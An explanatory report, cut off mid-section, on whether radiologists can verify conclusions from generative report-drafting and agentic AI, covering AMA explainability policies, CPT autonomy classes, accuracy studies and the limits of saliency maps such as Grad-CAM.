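# Whether physicians can verify the conclusions of generative and agentic AI in radiology

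## How generative and agentic tools differ from earlier radiology AI

Radiologists have used artificial intelligence (AI) for years, mostly programs that look for particular abnormalities and return a score or a mark on the image. Newer generative systems write the radiology report, or a draft of it, in prose. Agentic systems carry out several steps on their own, such as fetching an earlier scan and measuring a lesion on both that scan and the current one, and then combine the results. With either kind, a physician receives a set of statements about a patient and has to decide whether to sign them. The American Medical Association, the largest organisation of physicians in the United States, holds that clinical AI must be explainable and that physician judgement must stay central. Both requirements assume that the physician has some way to tell a correct statement from an incorrect one.

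### From scan to signed report

A physician who suspects a collapsed lung orders a chest radiograph and states the clinical question. A technologist takes the image, and the hospital's picture archive stores it. A radiologist reviews it alongside the patient's earlier images and notes, then dictates a report. The report usually has a "findings" part that describes the image and an "impression" that explains what the findings mean for the patient. The radiologist proofreads and signs the report, and the physician acts on it.

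A radiologist who signs a machine-written draft is responsible for every sentence in it and for any abnormality it omits. The American College of Radiology (ACR) practice parameter on communicating imaging findings requires an official interpretation by the interpreting physician after every examination. It also places interpretation, even preliminary, outside the role of technologists, nurses and other nonphysicians. The Canadian Association of Radiologists' *Communication of Diagnostic Imaging Findings* (2025) asks for careful proofreading to catch errors such as conflicting statements, and for the reporting radiologist to authenticate the final report whenever possible. a2z Radiology AI (2026), which sells drafting software in Europe, likewise says in its product announcement that the interpreting physician independently reviews the complete study and remains responsible for the diagnosis.

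### Three kinds of tool

A classifier takes an image and returns a score, a label or a marked region for each item on a fixed list. One example is DeepHealth's Chest XRay, which the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared in September 2026. Hall (2026) reports in *Foundation Model-Based Chest X-Ray AI Software Gets FDA Nod* that it detects and localises suspected abnormalities, including lung nodules and collapsed lungs. According to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026), the product is built on a foundation model, a large general-purpose network that developers adapt to particular tasks. The radiologist still receives a finding from a fixed list and its location on the image, as with earlier classifiers.

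A vision-language model takes images and text as input and writes text. The drafting software of the company Harrison.ai, for example, works from the current image, earlier images, the clinical history and earlier reports, as the company describes it in *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026). Here is an invented draft of the kind that such a model might write for a chest film from an emergency department:

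> There is a small right-sided pneumothorax. There is no consolidation. There is a 9 mm nodule. Unchanged since the earlier film.

A pneumothorax is air between the lung and the chest wall, which lets the lung collapse. Consolidation is lung tissue full of fluid or pus, as in pneumonia. A nodule is a small round spot that is often harmless but sometimes a tumour. The draft contains a finding with a location, a negative finding, a measurement and a comparison, and each needs a different kind of check.

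An agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out several steps. *Agentic Systems in Radiology* (Bluethgen, Van Veen et al., 2025) describes how an agent could draft a report. After the radiologist opens the study, the agent fetches earlier images from the archive, runs a chest X-ray model on the old and new images, fills in a report template from a database, and sends the draft back for review. *AI agents in radiology* (Koçak and Meşe, 2025) describes a longer sequence for a suspected stroke. The agent scores early damage on the head CT, finds the blocked vessel on a second scan, estimates how much brain tissue is already lost and how much is at risk, consults guidelines, and writes a preliminary report that flags the patient as a possible candidate for clot removal.

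| Tool | Input | Output | The pneumothorax in that form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | An image | Score, label or marked region from a fixed list | "Pneumothorax: 0.91", with a box over the top of the right lung |
| Vision-language model | Images and text | Free text | "There is a small right-sided pneumothorax." |
| Agent | A task, plus whatever the agent fetches on the way | Tool calls and their results, then free text | The same sentence, after calls to the archive and to a pneumothorax detector |

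### Why a score is easier to test than a paragraph

A pneumothorax detector looks for one condition, and its developer can fix one threshold above which it flags a film. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 films show a pneumothorax according to a trusted reference such as CT, and that the detector flags 90 of those 100 and 45 of the other 900. Its sensitivity, the share of patients with a pneumothorax whom it flags, is 90/100, or 90%. Its specificity, the share of patients without one whom it does not flag, is 855/900, or 95%. A physician who knows these two figures and roughly how common the condition is can work out, before opening a film, how likely a flag is to be right. If 2% of patients have a pneumothorax, 1,000 films would yield 18 correct flags and 49 false ones, so only about 27% of flags would be right despite the detector's good test results.

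A fixed output also makes it simple to repeat the test elsewhere. *“X-rays can detect reduced heart function”... ‘Explainable AI’ technology developed* (Jang, 2026) describes a South Korean program that predicts weak pumping of the heart from a chest X-ray. An existing commercial classifier, Lunit INSIGHT CXR, scores eight abnormal findings, and a second algorithm combines the scores. The developers measured an AUROC of 0.85 at the hospital that built the program and 0.73 at another hospital in Seoul. AUROC is the probability that the program gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The considerable drop is easy to see because both hospitals tested the program on the same task and measured the same kind of output.

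Classifiers were still not transparent. Koçak and Meşe list "black box" behaviour among the limitations of deep learning, the technique behind most modern classifiers. The network learns its own features from the data, and nobody can tell from its internal values why one film scored 0.91. The press account of the heart program calls it "explainable AI", and a physician can inspect the eight scores that enter the second stage, but cannot see how the first network arrived at its score for an enlarged heart. With the earlier tools, radiologists had a known error rate for a known question, and they could treat the output somewhat like a laboratory value.

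The four-sentence draft is free text, so it has no single threshold. Each sentence addresses a different question, the model might word it differently on another run, and the draft can also fail by leaving out a finding such as a rib fracture. The obvious test is to compare the draft with the report a radiologist wrote for the same film, but similar wording is a poor measure of accuracy. If the draft put the pneumothorax on the left instead of the right, nearly every word would still match, and a physician who acted on it might insert a drain into the wrong side of the chest.

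Alzughaibi (2026), in *Bridging semantics and clinical fidelity*, used the radiology model RadVLM to write reports for 3,000 public chest studies. The impressions averaged 0.498 on a measure of similarity in meaning to the reference reports. The findings averaged 0.251 on a measure of whether they named the same abnormalities and body parts, in the same relations, as the reference reports. The gap between the scores means little by itself because the scales are not interchangeable and the measures covered different parts of the report. The low second score is more informative, since it points to many factual mismatches in text that reads like a radiology report.

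Format can also lower a model's score. The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) compares the vendor's model with general-purpose ones on the vendor's own benchmark of 105 X-ray cases. Claude Opus 4.7 came last on a score for findings and diagnoses, with 31.9%. The vendor suggests this may be because its answers depart from the expected radiology format, in which case the score partly measures formatting.

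Anderson, writing in the daily bulletin of the Radiological Society of North America's 2025 meeting, reports on an exhibit that sorted existing measures of report quality into six families, from textual similarity to performance in real workflows. Scott Adams, the radiologist who presented it, argued that traditional measures reward similar text or correctness on a limited set of findings, and that the field needs measures that capture clinically significant errors. Researchers are trying to build them. *RadRef* (2026) scores a draft without a reference report by listing findings from the image and checking the draft for omissions and false statements. Such a measure must itself be validated, usually by checking whether it agrees with radiologists' error counts on a small annotated set. The standard is therefore still human readers, who are slow and expensive. *Comparative evaluation of generative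 AI models for chest radiograph report generation* (Lim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) relied on three chest radiologists to compare reports from five models with radiologists' own. They graded the reports without knowing the source of each, on four criteria that included clinical acceptability and invented findings.

A developer can partly test a generated report by treating each finding as if it came from a classifier. The company a2z Radiology AI has FDA clearance for 26 findings on abdominal CT, each with its own definition and performance test, and it describes its European drafting product as detecting 182 validated findings. These tests cover whether each finding is present or absent. A report that says "there is a 9 mm nodule" can be right about the nodule but wrong about its size, and "unchanged" is not one of the listed findings.

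Agents add a further difficulty because their intermediate steps need testing as well as their results. Bluethgen and colleagues consider AUROC sufficient for a narrow pneumothorax detector but inadequate for an agent, whose planning, tool use, outcome and effect on the surrounding workflow all need assessment. They point out that an agent may succeed despite faulty intermediate steps or fail after sound ones. A correct draft is therefore weak evidence that the agent worked properly.

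### What a physician would need in order to check the draft

Population figures aside, a radiologist with the four sentences on the screen has to settle whether they hold for one patient.

The pneumothorax is the easiest finding to verify. The radiologist needs the film at full resolution and looks on the right side for the thin edge of the collapsed lung, with no lung markings beyond it. The radiologist can use the side marker on the film to avoid confusing left and right. A skin fold can look like the lung edge, and in a doubtful case another film or a CT would show which it is.

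The statement "no consolidation" doesn't correspond to a specific spot on the image, so to check it, the radiologist must search both lungs, including the parts behind the heart and diaphragm. That amounts to reading the film again, so a draft report can save some typing but hardly any of the search.

The radiologist first has to find the nodule, because the sentence doesn't give its location, and then check the two end points of the measurement and the scale of the image. The exact size matters because it influences how soon the patient should have another scan, if at all. A nipple shadow can look like a nodule, and measuring its diameter would not reveal the mistake.

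To verify a comparison such as "unchanged since", the radiologist needs the earlier film, its date, and some assurance that it belongs to the same patient and that the model received it. A model trained on thousands of reports containing that phrase can produce it without any earlier film in its input. The phrase might also refer to the nodule, where stability is reassuring, to the pneumothorax, or to the whole chest, and the radiologist has to decide which before verifying the sentence.

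### Explanation and verification

Suppose the patient really has a small right-sided pneumothorax, and the software adds a line of reasoning: "A thin pleural line runs along the top of the right lung." This is an explanation, which here means anything a system shows a physician as the grounds for an output. A marked region, a source, a score or a record of steps would also count.

Now suppose that the patient already has a chest drain, the usual treatment for a larger pneumothorax, and that the model responded to the drain because drains and pneumothoraces often appear together in the films it learned from. The conclusion is true, but the rationale is false as an account of how the model reached it. The rationale is plausible, meaning that a physician finds it convincing, but it is not faithful, meaning that it does not reflect what produced the output. A heat map that highlighted the drain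 would be faithful, and it would be a useful warning because a radiologist would find it unconvincing.

Verification is separate from explanation. A physician verifies a conclusion by establishing whether it is correct from evidence other than the system's own claims. A radiologist who sees the edge of the lung on the film has verified the pneumothorax, and could have done so even if the software had offered no explanation. A faithful explanation can also accompany a wrong conclusion. For example, a model that mistook a skin fold for the edge of the lung might draw an accurate box around the fold. The box would help by showing the radiologist where to look, but the radiologist would still have to examine the image to find the mistake.

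Examination results suggest that a generative model can give a right answer without a right reason. OpenAI's o3 model scored 67% on questions from the Japanese radiology board examination using the text alone and 72% with the images, according to *LLMs perform well on Japanese radiology board exam*, from the radiology news site AuntMinnie. The model may hardly have needed the images for most of its correct answers, and a rationale that described an image in detail would not show that the model had used it. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes an experiment in which better rationales made readers less likely to reject correct suggestions, but also raised the odds that readers accepted incorrect ones by a factor of 1.71.

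### How accurate the models are on radiology cases

Checking matters because the models still make many errors on difficult cases. The most direct comparison with radiologists is *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025), a test by the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India that used 50 difficult "spot diagnosis" cases from several types of imaging. Board-certified radiologists got 83% right, trainees 45%, and GPT-5, the best of five general-purpose models, 30%. In November 2025, the lab tested a newer Google model on the same cases with the same prompt and marking rules. It scored 51%, higher than the trainees, according to CRASH Lab's *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*.

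For the second version, the lab expanded the test to 200 cases and 16 models and changed the scoring. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* explains that a model gives each diagnosis a confidence from 0 to 4, or answers "I don't know". A confident correct answer earns full points, a confident wrong answer loses as many, and "I don't know" scores zero. The radiologists scored 988.7 out of 2,000 possible points, and the best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored 758. But Gemini 3 Pro, the most accurate model, got nearly as many diagnoses right as the radiologists did.

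The shift from 30% to near parity took about a year, so the 2025 figures no longer represent the state of the art. However, several leading models still gave many wrong diagnoses with high confidence. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, and models built specifically for medicine did worse, attempting nearly every case and often getting it wrong. Confident errors are more troublesome than tentative ones for a physician reviewing a draft, because the physician can't tell from firm wording whether a diagnosis is correct.

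These cases are hard by design and ask for one diagnosis each. The percentages do not measure how often a model errs on an ordinary chest film, or how well it writes a whole report, with its negatives, measurements and comparisons. The available figures on those questions come largely from companies. Mosaic Clinical Technologies' *Vision-Language Model-Powered Radiology Shows Gains in Detection and Efficiency* covers an internal study of 237,905 examinations that radiologists had already read without AI. Panels of radiologists, blind to the source of each finding, reviewed a sample of the cases in which the model or the original report had flagged something. The additional findings by the models that they confirmed averaged about 40% across 50 conditions. That is a striking number if it holds up, but it counts only what the models added, so a reader cannot infer from it what the models missed.

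Accuracy also depends on where the model is used. SimonMed (2026), a chain of outpatient imaging centres, tested a report-writing model before and after further training on more than 150,000 of its own patients' examinations. Sensitivity for lung nodules rose from 62.6% to 80.8%, with a modest loss of specificity. Before this training, the model missed more than a third of the nodules in that population, and a radiologist could not have known this from the text of its fluent drafts.

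### What is cleared and what is in use

Radiology has far more authorised AI than any other specialty. According to a count summarised in GigHz's *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology* (2026), 1,094 of the 1,430 records on the FDA's public list up to December 2025 came from the agency's radiology panel. The count does not show how many hospitals use the products.

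Report-writing software is at an earlier stage in the United States. Three developers have announced Breakthrough Device Designation from the FDA: Cognita (a subsidiary of Mosaic) in March 2026, Aidoc (2026) in June and Harrison.ai in November. The designation gives a company closer contact with the agency during review but does not permit sale. Harrison.ai states that its drafting device is investigational and has not been cleared, and that only 16% of devices with the designation have obtained marketing authorisation. Radiologists at the Radiology Partners practice already use Cognita's models on patients' scans, though, under a research protocol in which they edit and sign the drafts.

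Other regulators have moved sooner. a2z-Drafter has the European CE mark as a class IIb medical device and covers CT of the head, chest, abdomen and pelvis; the company does not sell it in the United States. In South Korea, Deepnoid has a device licence for M4CXR, which turns a chest X-ray into a preliminary report in 2.3 seconds, as Herald Business' *딥노이드 “생성형 의료AI 상용화 시작”* reports. Routine use there has lagged behind approval. The Korea Times' *Korea's medical AI advances, but clinical adoption remains slow* (2026) reports that 549 AI medical devices have been approved and that national health insurance covers 49.

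Agents have the shortest record. Bluethgen and colleagues wrote in 2025 that agentic AI had not entered radiology practice. Since then it has entered in a limited way. Harrison.ai describes its FrontierOS, which the practice Frontier Radiology uses, as a radiology operating system with "agentic dictation", a feature that helps produce the report. None of these companies has announced clearance for an agent that chooses its own steps toward a diagnosis.

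## What the American Medical Association asks of clinical AI

The American Medical Association (AMA) makes policy through its House of Delegates, which votes on resolutions and council reports. These policies determine what the AMA lobbies for and what it tells physicians to expect from vendors, but they do not legally bind hospitals or software companies. The AMA's policies on AI have become much more specific since 2018.

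In that year's policy, *Augmented Intelligence in Health Care*, the AMA aimed to ensure that AI benefits patients and physicians, and to promote clinically validated, transparent tools. The AMA uses "AI" to mean "augmented intelligence". Manatt, a firm that helped it develop a governance toolkit, explains in *An AI Governance Framework for Providers from the AMA and Manatt* that the term emphasises that AI assists and enhances human intelligence rather than replacing it.

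In 2024, the delegates went further and held that clinical decisions influenced by AI must have specified points at which a human can intervene, and that a physician's judgement should come in earlier as the potential for harm grows. With few exceptions, someone able to override the model should be "in the loop". These clauses cover who makes the decision, and a year later the AMA addressed what the tool must show that person.

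### The 2025 policy on explainable tools

In June 2025, AMA delegates adopted a policy that clinical AI tools should be explainable and come with data on safety and efficacy, according to the AMA's summary, *AMA adopts new policy aimed at ensuring transparency in AI tools*. A tool counts as explainable if physicians and other qualified people can access the explanation of an output, interpret it, and act on it when deciding on a patient's care.

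The AMA says an independent third party, such as a regulator or a medical society, should determine whether an algorithm meets that standard, rather than relying on the developer's claim. For the South Korean program that predicts weak pumping of the heart, the third party would have to decide whether the eight scores open to inspection justify calling it "explainable AI".

The delegates also held that explainability must not replace other ways of showing that a tool is safe and effective, such as randomised trials. For example, a developer could not answer a question about missed pneumothoraces with a clear heat map.

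In the last main clause, the AMA accepts that intellectual property deserves some protection but holds that a developer's fear of infringement should not outweigh the need for explanation in medical AI. Developers do have reason to worry, because an explanation may give a competitor clues about how a product works. Companies often keep their algorithms secret because American law generally does not allow patents on mathematical formulas.

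The policy came from a 2025 report by the AMA's Council on Science and Public Health, *Explainability of Artificial/Augmented Intelligence and Machine Learning Algorithms*. The council recommended that explainable AI with safety and efficacy data be the "expected form" of clinical tools. It said that exceptions should be rare, and that a tool nobody can explain would still need safety and efficacy data before anyone adopted or approved it.

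Existing products fall well short of the default. The council cites a study of 104 FDA-cleared tools for interpreting medical images, fewer than half of which explained their output. It also cites a review of 692 AI devices that the FDA authorised between 1995 and 2023, which found that only 46% of sponsors had provided results of performance studies. Sponsors had therefore often not provided the evidence that was supposed to make up for a missing explanation.

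### The argument that an unexplained output sidelines the physician

The council defines explainable AI as algorithms whose decisions an expert in the field could understand and evaluate for accuracy or other external factors. Its first example is a program that researchers trained to tell wolves from huskies. The program did well, but it had learned to recognise snow, which appeared in every picture of a wolf. An expert who saw that the program based its answers on snow would have rejected them.

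The council bases an argument about physician autonomy on this. A physician who can see the grounds for an output can treat it as a recommendation and discard it when training and experience point the other way. Without those grounds, the physician has no way to judge the output's quality but may still feel compelled to act on it.

One version of a hypothetical program for advising on antibiotics returns only "treat" or "do not treat". The other compares the patient with 5,000 similar people, estimates an 80% chance of a mild viral infection and a 5% chance of a severe bacterial one, and advises against antibiotics because of side effects and resistance. The council points out that the longer answer may contain mistakes or leave out context. A physician who reads it can notice, for instance, that the software does not take into account a culture, the laboratory test that would best distinguish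 the two kinds of infection, and can give the advice less weight.

The argument is weaker for a radiologist than for the physician in that example. A radiologist who reads "small right-sided pneumothorax" with no explanation can still check the film. The council's worry applies fully when the physician cannot check the conclusion against the underlying data. Nobody estimates a heart's pumping function by eye from a chest X-ray, so a cardiologist who receives that prediction can only accept it, ignore it or order another test. An emergency physician who lacks the skill to read the images is in much the same position with a finished report.

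The council's example from practice is a warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that the records company Epic released in the mid-2010s without disclosing how it worked. Outside researchers found that it missed 67% of sepsis cases and generated alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients, when about 7% had sepsis. They found these errors by comparing the alerts with what happened to the patients, although the council presents the case as a problem with black boxes. An explanation attached to each alert might have helped clinicians dismiss some of the false ones, but it could not have helped them find the patients with sepsis for whom no alert appeared.

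Much of the report is about trust rather than verification. The council cites an experiment in which 81% of participants ignored an automated aid even though the researchers had told them it performed better than they did. It also cites findings that a single failure by a black-box tool can lead people to disregard it from then on, and suggests that explanations could overcome this reluctance. But greater willingness to use a tool is an improvement only if physicians also get better at telling its correct outputs from its wrong ones. The council quotes the FDA's warning, in draft guidance from January 2025, that poorly designed explanations could significantly mislead users.

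### The council's own doubts

The council acknowledges that full explainability may never be possible. One reason it gives is that AI cannot infer, guess or intuit, which is at least debatable for models that write out several steps of an argument. Its practical reason, that even a network's developers may be unable to follow the network's calculations, does not depend on that claim.

The council then describes techniques that give a partial view of how a model reaches its output. In occlusion sensitivity, a program hides one small part of an image at a time and records how far the tumour score falls, which yields a heat map. LIME (Locally-Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanation) fits a simple equation to the changes in the output and can include a patient's age or sex as well as the image. The council warns that this simplification may fail for patients unlike those in the training data.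 Both techniques, as the council describes them, depend on a score that rises or falls, but a draft report is a set of sentences with no single score of that kind. The council mentions conversational models, but its worked examples all involve a label, a likelihood or a recommendation to treat.

Medicine already relies on treatments that nobody can fully explain. Researchers still debate how acetaminophen (paracetamol) relieves pain, and the FDA does not require a known mechanism to approve a drug if the manufacturer shows that it is safe and effective. A strict rule requiring explanations would also exclude tools that find patterns unknown to medicine. In one study that the council cites, an algorithm detected type 2 diabetes with over 70% accuracy from recordings of 11 spoken words, and its developers could only guess why it worked. Because of these cases, the council allowed exceptions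 and required safety and efficacy data for every tool, explained or not.

### The policies of June 2026

A year later the delegates returned to AI with several resolutions. According to *AMA policies to ensure AI supports—not replaces—physician judgment*, their common principle is that AI should serve as an assistive tool and "not an autonomous decision-maker". The AMA agreed to work with specialty societies, regulators and developers on standards for evidence attribution (identifying the sources behind a recommendation) and for validation and explainability in decision support.

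*With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* (Henry, 2026), from the AMA's news service, reports that physicians should have enough information to make sound clinical decisions with AI support. Depending on the tool, this may include the data sources and a grading of the medical evidence. The request suits software that recommends a drug, because a physician can look up the trial behind the recommendation. It fits image reading less well, because the evidence for "there is a 9 mm nodule" is a patch of that patient's X-ray, and no publication can confirm the finding. A source, such as a guideline on how soon to scan a 9 mm nodule again, would help with the next step.

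The unsolved problems listed in the council report behind these resolutions include opaque model reasoning and "confabulations in generative models," meaning that a model invents something and presents it as fact. A separate resolution on AI-written clinical notes strongly recommends that physicians be trained in the benefits and potential harms of such notes before they use AI in the medical record. Radiology reports are part of that record, so the advice seems to apply to software that drafts them too.

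The resolution most relevant to agents concerns AI used in "autonomous or semiautonomous circumstances", including for diagnostics. The AMA will advocate laws requiring such tools to work within a physician-led team and at the direction of the treating physician. The tools would also need transparent, auditable data demonstrating safety and efficacy, and would be subject to appropriate rules on liability and documentation. The delegates also ordered a study of how governments might regulate or license AI that performs clinical functions.

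### From explanations to earned authority

*The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine*, the framework the AMA published in August 2026, shifts attention from the tool to the physician using it. It grew out of work with the Digital Medicine Society and sets out five enduring responsibilities, from preserving trust through human connection to preparing the next generation. On clinical judgement, it holds physicians responsible for weighing evidence, handling uncertainty and fitting decisions to the individual patient. On technology, it gives them a part in defining "where human oversight remains essential", which leaves open the possibility that oversight is not essential everywhere. The framework does not mention explainability.

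The AMA's framework commits the profession to preserving the "independent clinical expertise" that physicians need to oversee increasingly capable technology. A radiologist can catch an error in an AI draft only if they can read the film without it, and software can't supply that ability. The AMA's *Defining the physician's role in the digital and AI era of medicine* describes the framework as an initial direction that does not prescribe detailed approaches. The framework appeared in the same week as a viewpoint in the medical journal JAMA that predicted AI alone would outperform physicians in cognitive medical work, according to TechTarget's *AMA, DiMe launch AI framework for physicians amid rapid tech progress*.

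On October 13 the AMA released a framework for agentic AI that performs clinical functions. *American Medical Association Releases AI Governance Framework* (Kallur) quotes its central principle, that "clinical authority should be earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance". Authority and oversight can change as the evidence, performance, risk or technology changes. In this nonbinding guidance, the AMA asks health care providers to settle four matters: the AI's function, the evidence and the risk of failure, the authority and oversight under which it acts, and who is accountable. It also advises them to keep reassessing the evidence and the authority as they monitor the tool.

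Suppose a hospital wants an agent that finds a patient's earlier chest film, compares it with the new one and drafts the report's sentence on what has changed. The hospital would first specify that function, the patients and the setting. It would then measure how often the agent picks the wrong earlier film or overlooks a growing nodule, testing more rigorously because an overlooked cancer does serious harm. Next it would set the agent's permissions, perhaps allowing it to open the archive and write a draft but not to release a report. Accountability would depend on who had authority and control, who knew of the risks, and who could have prevented the harm, so the vendor, the hospital and the radiologist might each be accountable for a different failure. If the vendor replaced the underlying model, the hospital would reassess the evidence and could narrow the agent's permissions.

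On the same principle, a hospital could reduce its oversight after a long run of good results. In radiology, the American College of Radiology's practice parameter would also limit how far it could do so, since it requires a physician's official interpretation after every examination.

The AMA's 2025 policy treated explanation as the normal condition for using a clinical tool and also required test results. The October framework, in Kallur's summary, instead bases an agent's authority on its performance, and none of the four matters is whether the agent can explain a conclusion. A hospital could apply both, but they would conflict over an agent with excellent results and no usable explanation. Such an agent could gain authority under the October framework but would need one of the rare exceptions under the 2025 policy.

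### "Autonomous" as a billing class

The AMA also maintains Current Procedural Terminology (CPT), the code set American physicians use to bill for their services. Appendix S sorts the work software does into three classes. The work is assistive when the software detects clinically relevant data without analysing them or drawing a conclusion, such as by marking a spot on a film. It is augmentative when the software analyses or quantifies the data, such as by measuring the spot. In both classes, a physician must still interpret and report the result. The work is autonomous when the software interprets the data and reaches a clinical conclusion without a physician taking part at the time.

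Appendix S divides the autonomous class into three levels, according to what happens after the software reaches a conclusion. At level I the software offers a diagnosis or treatment options, and nothing happens until a physician acts. At level II it starts the diagnosis or treatment and gives the physician a chance to override it. At level III it starts managing the patient, and a physician who disagrees has to step in. The code set already contains an autonomous service, code 92229, for software that analyses retinal images at the point of care and produces a report. The AMA has also proposed codes for analyses that software performs without a physician.

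This seems to conflict with the June 2026 statement that AI is not an autonomous decision-maker, partly because "assistive" has two meanings. In the June principle it covers any software that supports a physician, whereas in the billing classes it names the most limited of three kinds of work. A billing code also only describes a service for payment and does not certify that the service is good practice.

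The statements are consistent if "decision" means the decision about a patient's care and "autonomous" in the codes describes only the analysis. Retinal software can conclude on its own that a patient has signs of diabetic eye disease, but a physician decides whether to use the software and what to do about the result. The conditions of June 2026 support this reading because they require an autonomous tool to work at the treating physician's direction. So does *AMA: Artificial intelligence can augment physicians but don’t call it doctor*, in which the AMA distinguishes AI as a supporting tool from the practice of medicine.

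This reading works well at level I but badly at level III, where treatment begins unless a physician objects. There, one has to rely on the "few exceptions" in the 2024 policy or on the idea that the physician decided in advance by putting the software into use.

It also has a drawback for radiology, where the physician's decision is largely the interpretation itself. If software could interpret a film on its own and a physician's judgement entered only in the choice of treatment, judgement would remain central to care even though no physician had verified what was on the film. Drafting software does not fit neatly into one class. It writes conclusions, as autonomous software does, but a radiologist interprets the film and signs the report, as in the other two classes. Whether it belongs in one of those two classes depends on how thoroughly the radiologist checks the draft.

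### Five requirements and what they leave open

Together, the policies contain five requirements, and a tool can meet some but not others. The requirements are easier to apply to a classifier with one output than to free text or a sequence of actions.

| Requirement | What the AMA asks for | Undefined for a draft report | Undefined for an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Physicians can obtain the explanation | Whether every sentence needs one, including negative findings | Whether they see the full trace (the stored record of its steps) or a summary |
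| Intelligibility | A trained expert can interpret it | Whether a readable rationale is enough if it is not faithful | How much of a long trace a physician must be able to follow |
| Ability to act | Physicians can use it in deciding on care | Whether it must lead them to something they can check | Whether they can correct a step or only the final text |
| Independent assessment | A third party decides whether the tool is explainable | How many drafts, and which kinds of sentence, that party should examine | Whether its verdict survives a change of model or tool |
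| Safety and efficacy | Data from trials or comparable tests | Which errors and omissions count, and how heavily | Whether to test each step, the result or the whole workflow |

The AMA has acknowledged some of this. Its 2025 policy commits it to a list of definitions for medical AI, and its 2026 policy commits it to standards for explainability. The AMA has also called for risk-based regulation of generative models in *AMA outlines path forward for FDA oversight of genAI in medicine*, which is relevant mainly to the last two rows of the table.

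The gap in the second row matters most for verification. The council refers to an explanation of how a device "arrived at its output", which implies that the explanation should be faithful. But it proposes testing only whether an expert can interpret the explanation and act on it. A rationale that describes the edge of a collapsed lung would pass that test even if the model had actually responded to a chest drain.

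The requirement that physicians be able to act on an explanation comes closest to verification, but it is less strict. Suppose the draft's "no consolidation" came with the comment that both lungs are clear. A physician could understand this comment and act on it by withholding antibiotics, but couldn't use it to check the conclusion, because it only repeats it. With a note that the view of the lung behind the heart is poor, the radiologist would at least know where to look again.

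Independent assessment also evaluates a product as a whole, so it does not establish whether the particular explanation in front of a physician is sound. If a specialty society examined 500 drafts and found the explanations sound in 480, a radiologist reading the next draft would know that the explanations are usually sound but would still have to check this one.

For autonomous tools, the June 2026 resolution requires auditable data on safety and efficacy. Those data show how a tool performs overall, but a hospital could have plenty of them and still be unable to reconstruct what an agent did for a particular patient. The AMA asks for more from health insurers. When a health plan uses AI in refusing to pay for care, Henry reports, the AMA wants the law to require that the physician and the patient receive the specific clinical logic, the evidence-based sources and the tool's version history.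 It also wants audits at least yearly and after any material change to the model. A radiologist who must sign an agent's draft could use the same information, starting with which version of the model wrote the draft and which earlier film the agent opened.

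## Pointing to the evidence on the image

The saliency map is the most widely used explanation in radiology, according to *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for practising radiologists. It is a heat map of the pixels estimated to have most affected a model's output. Developers designed these maps for classifiers, but some report-writing models instead attach a box to each finding they describe. The radiologist can use either to see where to look on the image, so their usefulness depends on how often they mark the right place.

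### How Grad-CAM makes a heat map

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, obtained maps similar to those from occlusion sensitivity but with far less computation, using one forward pass through the network and part of a backward pass.

Grad-CAM works on a convolutional network, which processes an image in layers. Each layer produces a set of feature maps, which are small grids of numbers that record how strongly a learned pattern, such as a curved edge, appears at each position. Grad-CAM uses the feature maps from the last convolutional layer. Here, y is the network's score for pneumothorax, and Aₖ(i, j) is the value of feature map k at row i and column j.

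The program first calculates how much y would change if each value in a feature map rose slightly. It averages these gradients over all Z positions in the map:

> αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂y/∂Aₖ(i, j)

The average, αₖ, is a single weight for the whole feature map. It is positive if the pattern raises the pneumothorax score and negative if the pattern lowers it. The program then multiplies each feature map by its weight, adds the results position by position, and replaces any negative total with zero:

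> L(i, j) = max(0, Σₖ αₖ Aₖ(i, j))

Suppose a network had only two feature maps with four positions each. One has the value 4 at the top left, zeros elsewhere and a weight of 0.5. The other has the value 6 at the bottom right, zeros elsewhere and a weight of −0.2. The weighted totals are 2 at the top left and −1.2 at the bottom right, so only the top left is highlighted. The program then stretches this small grid to the size of the film and colours it.

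The grid in the original paper had 14 by 14 positions. On a film 35 cm wide, each position would be 2.5 cm wide, so a 9 mm nodule would fill only a small part of one. The colour can therefore indicate a region of the lung but can't outline a nodule.

The arithmetic also limits what the map can add to the score. In many networks, the last step averages each feature map and adds up the averages with fixed weights. Apart from a constant, the score is then the average of the heat map's values before the program removes the negative ones. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, conclude that for such networks the map spreads the score over the image and is not independent evidence about the decision.

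### Do the maps depend on what the model learned?

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back, and regenerated the saliency maps at each stage. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a map that explains the trained network should change a great deal. They also trained a network on data with shuffled labels until it had memorised over 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels.

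Grad-CAM passed both tests, as did a map of the plain gradients. Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM produce sharper maps, but these hardly changed as the researchers randomized the network's weights. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without any training. On a chest film, such a map would follow the borders of the heart and lungs and might look sensible to a radiologist. Adebayo and colleagues therefore warn against judging maps by eye.

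They used photographs, handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. Arun, Gaw and colleagues repeated the random-weights test on chest radiographs in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020) and got partly different results. Five of eight methods failed on pneumothorax films and two on pneumonia films, but Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM passed on both. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) describes a reformulated test that Guided Backprop also passes. Whether a method passes evidently depends on the images and on how much change the researchers require. Passing also shows only that the map responds to the model's weights, and does not establish that one patient's map is faithful.

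### Comparing the maps with radiologists' outlines

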